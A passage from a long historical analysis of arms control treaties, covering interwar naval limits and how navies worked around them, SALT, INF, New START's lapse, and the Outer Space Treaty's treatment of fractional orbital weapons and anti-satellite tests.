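| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty covered *Ryūjō*, which was still under construction, by redefining a carrier as any such ship "whatever its displacement". It held most submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, though France could keep the *Surcouf*. It also required each party to report the tonnage, dimensions and largest gun of every new cruiser, destroyer and submarine, a requirement that had covered only capital ships and carriers in 1922.

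The negotiators also set terms for substituting one type of ship for another. The United States could exchange each of its last three 8-inch cruisers for 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns, so a ton of heavy cruiser counted as about one and a half tons of light cruiser. Navies could also move up to 10 percent of a category's tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers.

The limit on 8-inch cruisers restrained construction. The British navy minister told Parliament that Britain would cancel three such ships and that Japan would stop at the 12 it had (Hansard, 1930). The United States would cut its programme from 23 to 15, with an option on three more. The count for 1937 was 15 British, 12 Japanese and 18 American ships, each fleet at its ceiling.

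Navies then turned to the ships that the new treaty exempted or limited less strictly. Warships of up to 600 tons were exempt, and the Italian, Japanese and French navies were soon designing torpedo boats to fit the exemption, while the British were designing a class of small escorts. France and Italy had signed the treaty but were not bound by its ceilings. According to Hansard's *Naval Armaments*, in late 1931 none of the five powers was building a battleship, but France was building 31 submarines and Italy 29, compared with 15 for Britain, the United States and Japan combined.

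Light cruisers could still weigh up to 10,000 tons, which encouraged navies to build them as large as the heavy ones. The U.S. Naval Institute essay explained in 1931 that a 6-inch gun fires two to three times as many shots a minute as an 8-inch gun, so a light cruiser with nine to twelve 6-inch guns could overwhelm a treaty cruiser at ranges where its shells could penetrate.

The essay also described a hybrid that the American navy was considering, a cruiser with eight 6-inch guns and a flight deck. The London treaty let each party fit flight decks to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage, and such a ship did not count as a carrier because carrying aircraft was not its "exclusive" purpose. The word "sole" left a similar gap in the gas declaration of 1899.

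### Hulls built for conversion

The London treaty classed cruisers by the size of their guns, which are easier to change than hulls. Japan had filled its quota of twelve 8-inch cruisers, so it used its light cruiser tonnage for the four ships of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) describes the hull as effectively that of a heavy cruiser and reports that the navy always meant to replace the turrets with new ones carrying ten 8-inch guns in all. The navy made the change after the treaties had expired.

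The Mogami class kept to the letter of the London treaty's rules on guns, because Article 15 concerned the gun that a cruiser was "carrying", not the largest one its structure could take. This was hedging more than evasion, since until Japan refitted the ships with larger guns, it had only light cruisers and the means to turn them quickly into heavy ones. A navy's breakout time is the time its dockyards need, and changing the turrets on an existing hull takes much less time than the years needed to build a heavy cruiser from nothing.

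The same method worked for carriers. The London treaty exempted naval auxiliaries, such as supply and depot ships, if they met conditions that included a top speed of no more than 20 knots, no armour and no fittings for landing aircraft. The conditions applied to the ship as it stood, so they did not rule out a hull with room for a flight deck. In the mid-1930s Japan laid down two submarine tenders (support ships for submarines) designed to allow conversion, and later turned them into the carriers *Zuihō* and *Shōhō*, which served in the Pacific War.

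Converting passenger liners into warships was an older idea. The Washington treaty forbade peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from strengthening decks for guns of up to 6 inches. It did not mention flight decks, and the U.S. Naval Institute essay assumed that converted liners would add to the carrier fleet in wartime. Japan's navy subsidised two large liners that became the carriers *Junyō* and *Hiyō*. Construction began in 1939, when Japan was no longer under any naval limits, so the ships illustrate the method but not treaty evasion.

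Conversion is hard to regulate because ships vary in how easily they can be converted, and the features that help, such as a wide turret ring or a strong deck, also have innocent uses. A treaty that banned every hull capable of conversion would ban much ordinary shipping. The Washington negotiators allowed conversion when it suited them, letting each navy turn battlecruisers due to be scrapped into carriers.

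### Overweight ships and Japan's exit

Some ships broke the tonnage limits. Italy tried to keep its Trento cruisers of the mid-1920s close to the 10,000-ton limit, but the Zara class that followed was well over 11,000 tons. Its Littorio battleships of the 1930s exceeded 40,000 tons against a limit of 35,000, and Italy reported them as compliant. Japan understated the tonnage of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, according to Hoffman. Japan's Mogami class complied with the limits on guns but displaced over 12,000 tons, and Naval Gazing calls its ships probably the worst offenders against the tonnage limit.

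Governments could easily violate the treaties in secret because neither provided for inspection. Each reported its own figures, and the others could check them only by estimating from photographs, gossip and spies' reports. Ships were easier to count than to weigh, which probably helps explain why the limit on the number of 8-inch cruisers was kept while the limit on their weight was broken.

Hoffman thinks the cheating hardly mattered, because Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal came from better tactics, training and weapons, and air power decided most later battles. He may be right about the war, but his argument does not show how the false figures affected trust or planning before it.

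France broke the limits openly. In 1935 it laid down the battleship *Richelieu*, which, together with two battleships already under construction, exceeded the 70,000 tons of new battleships it was allowed. It began another less than three weeks before the treaty expired. When Britain objected, the French government pointed to the naval agreement that Britain had just made with Germany, which undid the naval limits of the Treaty of Versailles.

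Japan built its Yamato-class battleships, which Hoffman puts at 72,000 tons, without breaking the letter of the Washington treaty. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would end the treaty, two years before the earliest date on which the treaty could lapse, as Article XXIII required. It began designing the ships in 1934 and laid down the first in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. The treaty limited building and acquiring ships but did not mention designing them, so Japan could use the notice period to prepare.

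Japan left more for political reasons than technical ones. Maurer and Maurer argue that in the 1920s its leaders feared losing a race against American industry. By the 1930s, with the United States in depression and turning inward, Japan's navy had come to believe that American shipyards would matter little if American politicians would not use them. A new London treaty in 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and lowered the limit on their guns to 14 inches. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty made the gun limit conditional on the other Washington powers joining, but Japan and Italy stayed out.

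### Did the treaties work?

Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the Washington treaty "re-channeled" naval competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he called the ten-year holiday a fiction. Costlow draws the general lesson that limits on one weapon move the race to others. He quotes the historian Stephen Roskill's judgment that the conference had "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of one class of ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, the treaty raised spending "all along the line" because navies now wanted faster destroyers to attack the treaty cruisers with torpedoes, better-armed carriers to fight them off and perhaps a new kind of battlecruiser to hunt them.

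There was a new race, but it was much smaller than the old one. By Krepon's figures, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, or 1,777,000 in all. The 8-inch cruisers that the London treaty later allowed them came to 435,200 tons, about a quarter as much. Adding their full submarine allowance brings the share to a third. The comparison is rough, since many of the scrapped ships were old, a ton of submarine probably cost more than a ton of battleship, and destroyers are not counted. Still, the new ships seem unlikely to have equaled the ones given up.

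The holiday did restrain battleship building. The London treaty extended it to 1936, and in those 15 years Japan completed no new battleships and Britain completed only the two it had negotiated the right to build. Governments also saved money, one of the treaty's stated aims. Maurer and Maurer recount that Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future". In Britain, where the economy had shrunk by 9.7 percent in 1921, the press was campaigning against warship spending.

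The treaty may not have caused the savings. Costlow argues that arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already taken. Congress had rejected President Wilson's larger programme, and Britain was already cutting its navy. Hoffman agrees about the facts, and says that the British and American navies would have been no bigger without treaties. If so, the treaties deserve little credit for Western savings or blame for weakening the Western navies, and Hoffman cannot use the savings as evidence that the treaties worked.

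The better argument for the treaty comes from Britain's position in 1921. A government that wants to stop building warships may continue because it fears that its rivals will. A shared limit lets all of them stop, even if each already wanted to. Katō's advisers in Tokyo reasoned similarly. They disliked the 60 percent ratio with the United States but accepted it because they expected a much more intense race if the conference failed.

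The London treaty seems to have restrained Japan more directly. Hoffman reports that Japanese building programmes fell to a post-war low in 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government was enforcing both the treaty and budget cuts. Here, too, both limited building, and it is not possible to say how much each contributed.

The claim that the treaties encouraged innovation is strongest for aircraft carriers. After 1922 the battleship quotas were mostly full and the carrier quotas mostly empty. Somogyi and Blanton think this did much to encourage carrier building. A navy with a half-built battlecruiser could scrap it or turn it into a carrier. American admirals would not have chosen this themselves, as the navy's general board put battleship modernisation first in its budget requests and carriers last. In 1934, with the end of the limits in sight, the navy's programme asked for seven battleships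 and one carrier. Hoffman concludes that *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the forerunners of the big carriers that helped win the Pacific War, existed only because of the treaties.

That was useful to the United States, but the treaty was meant to reduce competition in arms, and its limits moved every party's money towards the aircraft carrier, which was about to make the battleship obsolete. Japan converted two capital ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, under the same article. Both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were the battleships that the treaty had regulated.

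The other aim in the preamble, peace, failed within 20 years, and critics partly blame the treaties. Costlow argues that British and American leaders kept hoping for further agreements when they should have rearmed, and that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might scrap. Their slow start gave Japan a reason to strike in 1941, before they caught up. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930, wrote in his memoirs that "Congress and the President, supported by the public", not the treaty, had stopped the building.

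Stimson's reply is persuasive about the limits themselves. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed, and in 1936 American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. The limits therefore cannot be what kept the navy small. The reply does not fully answer Costlow's point about expectations, which could have discouraged building even below the limits. But Congress was also cutting the navy's budget before there was any treaty to raise expectations, so they were probably the lesser cause.

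## Nuclear treaties that capped one quantity while another grew

The warheads that nuclear negotiators feared were harder to count than the ships that naval negotiators had limited, because warheads are small enough to move by truck and outsiders cannot see them inside a closed missile. The nuclear negotiators therefore limited things that satellites and seismometers could detect, such as missile silos and test explosions.

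### SALT I and the warheads it left out

In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements, together called SALT I. One was the ABM Treaty, and the other was a five-year freeze on launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles (text in *Interim Agreement*, 2021).

The freeze stopped both countries from starting new fixed silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. The United States could have up to 710 submarine missile tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to retire older launchers to exceed its starting total of 656 or 740. The two countries checked each other's compliance by "national technical means", chiefly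 satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's.

The agreement permitted modernisation and did not limit the number of warheads on a missile, which was about to rise because of multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). After a MIRVed missile's main engines burn out, its upper stage adjusts course before releasing each warhead, so that each falls on a different target. The American Minuteman III carried up to three warheads and the submarine-launched Poseidon up to ten. The United States put its first Minuteman IIIs on alert in 1970, and the Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974.

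The table below adds up the land-based and submarine missiles listed in Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*. It leaves out bombers, which SALT I did not limit.

| | Launchers, 1972 | Warheads, 1972 | Launchers, 1979 | Warheads, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 4,028 | 1,710 | 7,232 |
| Soviet Union | 2,050 | 2,005 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

The United States and the Soviet Union together had 9 percent more launchers in 1979 than in 1972, and more than twice as many missile warheads. The extra Soviet launchers were on submarines, as the agreement allowed. With bomber weapons included, the American warhead total rose from 7,873 to 10,800 and the Soviet total from 2,573 to 6,571. The Pentagon's published estimates were lower but show the same pattern.

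Both governments knew that the freeze did not limit warheads. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, explains that the Soviet Union got more launchers because the United States was ahead in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. The missing limit suited the Americans, and their MIRV programme was under way before the freeze, so the growth in warheads was only partly substitution. The United States kept its lead in total warheads, including bomber weapons, through the 1980s, but by the end of 1977 the Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles. Soviet missiles generally had a larger throw-weight (the weight a missile can carry towards its targets), so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs.

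MIRVs also increased the reward for striking first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need 200. In the late 1970s, American critics of SALT similarly warned that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles would put two on almost every American silo.

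*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet archives to show that this fear was exaggerated. American intelligence thought that half of the warheads on the newest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the distance at 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a hardened silo. Podvig estimates that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier. American submarines could have retaliated in any case. The fear still helped to justify a new American build-up, including the MX, a missile with ten warheads.

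The number of silos did stop growing under the freeze. The Soviet ICBM force grew from 333 launchers in 1966 to 1,547 in 1972, then shrank to 1,398 by 1979. It is uncertain how much of this was due to the treaty, because Soviet construction had already slowed by 1972 and the United States had built no additional silos since 1967.

### The missile that was not "heavy"

The Americans particularly feared the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile. Article II of the freeze therefore banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree on what "heavy" meant. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced that it would count any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light one. The statement was unilateral, so it did not bind the Soviet Union.

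The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11, a light missile that usually carried one warhead, with the SS-19, which was considerably larger and carried six. By 1984 it had 360 SS-19s, which carried a third of its ICBM warheads. The United States raised the matter in 1975 but did not call the missile a violation. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a hostile paper in the CIA's files, calls the SS-19 "an obvious circumvention" of Article II.

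The SS-19 is a weaker case of evasion than the *Ryūjō*, the carrier that Japan designed around a definition it had accepted. The SS-19 can defensibly be called circumvention, since the Soviet government knew exactly what the Americans were trying to prevent, but it had openly refused the American definition before either side signed. The Americans accepted an agreement without the definition and then treated their own statement as if it were part of the text.

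A second imprecise term limited the size of silos. The parties agreed that modernisation would not increase a silo's dimensions by more than "10-15 percent", without saying whether this applied to the diameter, the depth or both. A 15 percent increase in diameter alone raises a silo's volume by 32 percent, and the same increase in both dimensions raises it by 52 percent.

### How SALT II changed the count

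Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021) sets out its main limits:

| What the treaty counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 |
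| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but each side could observe the other's flight tests. So once a party had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, the treaty counted every missile of that type as MIRVed, even if some carried a single warhead. A similar rule applied to launchers. The treaty also froze the number of warheads on existing types of ICBM, allowed each side one new type with at most ten warheads, and limited submarine missiles to 14 each. It banned the encryption of test signals where that would impede verification.

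SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile then in service. That missile was the SS-19, which had exploited the earlier lack of a definition and still counted as light under the new one. The treaty also replaced the earlier, vague percentage limit on silo growth with a cap of 32 percent on increases in volume. Other articles banned missiles that put warheads into partial orbit and prohibited circumvention of the treaty.

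The counting rules were much better, but the ceilings were high. In the *Statement of Data on the Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the United States declared 496 submarine launchers with MIRVed missiles. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs brought its total to 1,046 MIRVed launchers. The Soviet Union had 752. Both could add more and stay under the limit of 1,200.

The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, and the limits on MIRVed launchers largely held. In 1984, by Norris and Cochran's count, the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBMs, two below the ceiling. In 1985 the United States took a missile submarine out of service to stay within its limit. Yet Soviet missile warheads rose from 6,003 in 1979 to 9,308 in 1986, while the number of launchers fell slightly. Ronald Reagan, who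 accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in other ways, abandoned its limits in May 1986.

### Either side of 5,500 kilometres

SALT counted a land-based missile as intercontinental if it could fly more than 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' mainlands. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of just over 5,000 kilometres and up to three warheads. It could strike almost any NATO member in Europe, and the SALT ceilings did not cover it. The SS-20 replaced older missiles that had threatened Europe since the 1960s, so it should not be treated as a product of the SALT limits. But it alarmed European leaders more because the superpowers were then limiting only the weapons aimed at each other, as *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) explains.

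The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and, for the first time, let each other's inspectors visit missile bases. They kept the warheads, and the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

In May 2012 Russia flew its RS-26 ballistic missile about 5,800 kilometres, just beyond the ranges that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty judged the range of a new ballistic missile by the longest distance it had flown in tests, so the RS-26 counted as an ICBM and was legal. In later tests it flew only about 2,000 kilometres, a useful range for hitting targets in Europe. American officials did not call this a violation, and *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan 2017) quotes a State Department report that distinguishes the RS-26 from the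 cruise missile that Washington did consider illegal.

As an ICBM, the RS-26 would have counted against Russia's limits under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, so each one deployed would have taken the place of another missile. Russia reportedly shelved it in 2018. In November 2024, five years after the INF Treaty ended, Russia fired a missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26.

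The United States also used a gap in the INF Treaty, which banned possessing, producing and flight-testing the missiles but allowed early research. In the 2018 defence budget, Congress authorised $58 million for research on a ground-launched missile of the forbidden range. The Russian ambassador called this a first step towards violating "the soul of the treaty". By Washington's account, however, Russia had already secretly deployed a forbidden cruise missile, which weakened the objection. The United States cited that missile when it left the treaty in August 2019, and the limits lapsed.

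### Testing underground

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its preamble states the aims of ending all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and stopping radioactive contamination of the environment. Negotiators had tried for a complete ban, but seismic readings were not always enough to distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the treaty left underground tests legal. The American military chiefs supported it only on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground testing.

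By the usual tallies, the two countries carried out about 450 tests in the eight years from 1955 to 1962, despite a moratorium of almost three years, and about 470 in the eight years from 1964 to 1971. Testing peaked in 1962, at 175 tests, and after the treaty the annual number stayed between roughly 45 and 75. When the treaty was signed, the United States had already begun moving its tests underground, but the Soviet Union had hardly started. The warheads for Minuteman III and Poseidon entered production in 1970, so the test ban did little to slow the weapons that SALT I later did not count.

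The treaty, which is still in force, failed in its first aim but largely succeeded in its second, reducing fallout. The average person's radiation dose from fallout peaked around 1963, at roughly 5 percent of the natural background, and has since fallen to a fraction of one percent. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The ban also made very large weapons hard to test. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons above ground in 1961, while no underground test much exceeded five megatons.

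### Exercises just under the threshold

The Vienna Document, which European states, the United States and Canada first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, is a political commitment, not a treaty. It is meant to make surprise attack harder by letting other states see military exercises. A state must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if it involves at least 9,000 troops, and must invite observers if it involves at least 13,000. Separate thresholds apply to tanks and artillery.

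In September 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad ("West"), 300 below the number at which the Vienna Document requires observers. Western estimates were several times higher, and Germany's defence minister spoke of more than 100,000. Both figures could be true in a sense, because the Vienna Document counts troops in the same activity under a single operational command, so a government that runs several exercises at once under separate commands can report each one separately. Outsiders would have needed observers to find out whether the commands were separate. Belarus invited some observers voluntarily.

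The document also waives advance notice for exercises that are a surprise to the troops taking part. In February 2014 Russia ordered such an exercise for about 150,000 soldiers while it was seizing Crimea.

Even so, the rules gave neighbours dates, places and a declared number to compare with their own intelligence. For years, states exchanged data on their forces and accepted inspections. The document still exists, but Russia has largely stopped taking part since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

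### After New START

New START came closest to counting the warheads themselves. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors could check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The exception was bombers, each of which counted as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source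 told the newspaper that the two governments were not talking.

In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's text of the agreement, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks and no timetable for the dialogue.

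The United States and Russia have no agreed ceiling on warheads or launchers. Both kept to New START partly by loading some missiles with fewer warheads than they can carry. They can put warheads back on those missiles much faster than they can build new missiles.

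## Space weapons and the words of the Outer Space Treaty

New START has lapsed, but the Outer Space Treaty still forbids the United States and Russia to put even one nuclear warhead in orbit. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year. The US State Department published the text with a commentary as *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Under Article IV, which contains the arms control rules, the parties agree not to "place in orbit around the Earth" anything that carries a nuclear weapon or another weapon of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in outer space "in any other manner". The article's second paragraph reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

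| Place | What Article IV forbids | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit and the rest of outer space | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction placed or stationed there | Conventional weapons, military satellites, and missiles that pass through on the way to a target |
| The Moon and other celestial bodies | Weapons of mass destruction, military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres | Soldiers and equipment used for research or other peaceful purposes |
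| Land, sea and air | Nothing | Anti-satellite missiles, and the development of weapons meant for orbit |

The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction" or "orbit", or say where outer space begins. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, most readers take "weapons of mass destruction" to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to visits from other parties, but no article lets one party look inside another's satellite. A party can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

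### The bomb that came down early

On 3 November 1967, 24 days after the treaty entered into force, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would attack from orbit. American officials called it a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS).

An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls in an arc. McNamara (1967) explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* that the new weapon would instead enter a very low orbit, about 160 kilometres up, and coast until it was about 800 kilometres and three minutes from its target. A rocket would then slow it so that it dropped out of orbit. The missile was a version of the SS-9, the heavy Soviet missile that later worried the SALT negotiators. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The FOBS of War* (2005) describes a route that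 went south over the polar region and approached the United States from the south.

This route avoided the American early-warning radars, which faced north. Flying low also helped, because a ground radar cannot detect objects below its horizon. Based on geometry alone, it can detect an object 1,300 kilometres up from about 3,750 kilometres away, but one 160 kilometres up from only about 1,400 kilometres, which a satellite covers in about three minutes.

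Fractional orbital bombardment meant a lighter warhead and poorer accuracy. McNamara estimated the warhead at one to three megatons. Estimates of the typical miss range from 1,100 metres (Gyűrösi's *The Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Program*, 2010) to more than three miles (Air & Space Forces Association). Either would make the weapon poorly suited to attacking hardened silos. McNamara thought its most likely targets were the bases of America's 500 to 600 bombers, which needed warning to get off the ground. He said new over-the-horizon radars would restore about 15 minutes of warning.

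The dates below come mainly from FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, and from the Air & Space Forces Association.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1962 | The Soviet government approves development of the missile |
| October 1963 | A UN resolution asks states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit |
| December 1965 | First flight test |
| 25 January 1967 | First of nine test launches that year, two days before the treaty opens for signature |
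| 28 October 1967 | Last of the nine, 18 days after the treaty enters into force |
| 19 November 1968 | Deployment begins |
| 25 August 1969 | First regiment goes on alert; the force eventually has 18 silos |
| January–February 1983 | The last missiles leave service |

The American government knew about the Soviet tests before it was bound by the treaty. On 14 August, State Department intelligence sent the secretary of state a note on them, Hughes's *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (1967). The tests' purpose was still open to argument on 17 October, when a memo in the White House file on orbital weapons concluded that the Soviets were most likely practising returning spacecraft from the Moon.

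### Why a fractional orbit did not count

At the November press conference, a reporter asked whether the Soviets had agreed to keep weapons out of space. McNamara replied that a fractional orbit was not a violation because the Soviets had "agreed not to place warheads in full orbit", although the word "full" does not appear in Article IV.

Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the White House's National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the next day. In a memo now filed with McNamara's transcript, he argued that a craft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early. He thought the Soviet tests were legal only because they carried no nuclear warhead, and that with one aboard even a partial orbit would break the treaty.

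Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, agreed that the absence of a warhead was the main point, since the treaty did not forbid developing or testing systems that could carry one. But he thought Welsh had misread the word "orbit". The negotiators had wanted to stop states from stationing nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime for terror or blackmail, and had deliberately avoided the question of missiles that pass through space. Keeny put the new weapon in the same category as those missiles.

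The State Department went further, telling American embassies in a cable on 10 November that even a test with a live warhead would be legal because the warhead would not complete an orbit. It added that the treaty would not stop the United States from building the same weapon.

Welsh was right about the physics, and McNamara himself had described the payload as dropping "out of orbit", but Keeny had the better argument from the text. Article IV's ban on stationing weapons in space "in any other manner" implies that placing them in orbit is one manner of stationing them, and a warhead that crosses space in under 90 minutes on its way to a target is hardly stationed there. The dispute had little practical effect because the missiles stood in silos in peacetime, with no warheads in orbit, so the Soviet Union could have broken Article IV with them only by starting a nuclear war.

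Whether this was evasion depends on how one reads the treaty's purpose. Aaron Stein of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) that the Soviet Union violated the treaty's spirit. He is right if the purpose was to prevent surprise attack from space. If the purpose was the one Keeny described, the weapon left it largely intact. The evidence that the Soviets intended to evade the treaty is also weak, because they had approved the missile almost five years earlier as a way to get around radars.

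The weapon shortened the Soviet Union's breakout time. Keeny pointed out that it could clearly make several orbits, so the Soviet government could leave warheads in orbit whenever it chose. He advised colleagues to play down the distinction between partial and full orbits, because they had not worked out how to respond if the Soviets flew a full orbit and nobody could tell whether the weapon carried a warhead.

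Stein thinks Washington overlooked the weapon because it was too inaccurate to threaten the American deterrent and because the new treaty mattered more. Keeny's papers support the second reason. In a statement he drafted for use in the Senate, he warned that unprovable charges would degrade the treaty. The cable suggests that Washington also wanted to keep the same option open for the United States.

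States closed the gap by banning the weapon by name. Article IX of SALT II, as summarised in NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, banned systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 12 of the 18 silos and convert the rest. SALT II never entered into force, but the Soviets retired the missiles anyway. By then they had submarine missiles that could strike with as little warning. The START treaty of 1991 repeated the ban but expired in 2009, and New START omitted the ban. No treaty now forbids the weapon by name. In May 2026 Russia tested Sarmat, a heavy missile that Stein expects will use the southern route.

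### China's flight around the world

In the summer of 2021 China tested a weapon that flew in much the same way but carried a hypersonic glide vehicle, a craft that steers through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The Pentagon later estimated that it flew about 40,000 kilometres, roughly the distance around the Earth, before coming down in China. The Financial Times, which broke the story that October, reported that it missed its target by about two dozen miles. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, said the test was close to a "Sputnik moment". China's foreign ministry said it was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

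A Soviet warhead could not correct its course after leaving orbit, but a glide vehicle can. This could remove the inaccuracy that had reassured McNamara, and Stein thinks China is close to an accurate system. There is no public evidence that the vehicle carried a nuclear warhead, so the test was legal even on Welsh's strict reading of Article IV.

### Tests and satellites with two uses

Article IV does not mention weapons fired at satellites from the ground. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Other governments objected to the debris but could not cite a ban on the weapon.

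A state can avoid even the protests by calling an anti-satellite test missile defence. An interceptor that can hit a warhead above the atmosphere can generally hit a satellite at the same height, and the satellite is the easier target because its path can be predicted days ahead. The United States showed this in February 2008, when a warship destroyed a failing American spy satellite with an SM-3, a missile defence interceptor, after engineers had changed the interceptor's software. In July 2014 China announced a successful missile defence test, but the US State Department said it was actually a non-destructive anti-satellite test.

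Both descriptions of the 2014 test could be accurate, since a flight aimed at a missile or an empty point in space gives engineers much of the data they would need to attack a satellite. The United States promised in 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly urged other states to do the same. The promise is meant to limit debris, so a government could keep it and still perfect the weapon through flights like these.

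Satellites that approach other satellites are even harder to classify, because a craft that can take hold of a dead satellite can also take hold of a working one. In 2020 an American company's spacecraft docked with an ageing communications satellite to extend its life, and in 2022 a Chinese one towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way. But Stein reports that two Russian satellites, Cosmos-2542 and Cosmos-2558, stalked classified American satellites in 2020 and 2022.

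The Soviet Union had already turned the same manoeuvres into a weapon. Its IS interceptor, which Stein says was operational from 1978 to 1993, entered orbit, used radar to close in on its target and exploded nearby. It carried a conventional charge, so Article IV did not apply. One Soviet design bureau also studied a version that would inspect its target before attacking, so a cautious observer cannot treat an inspection as harmless.

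Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to a rule. It requires parties to show "due regard" for each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, but it sets no minimum distance between spacecraft. A distance would be easier to police than an intention because radars and telescopes can measure it.

### What "peaceful" means

Some lawyers and governments have tried to use the word "peaceful" to close these gaps. If it means non-military, the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes could rule out every weapon in space, a conclusion the Arms Control Association attributes to some analysts. The United States has long held that "peaceful" means non-aggressive, which would let a state put any conventional weapon in orbit as long as it does not use the weapon unlawfully.

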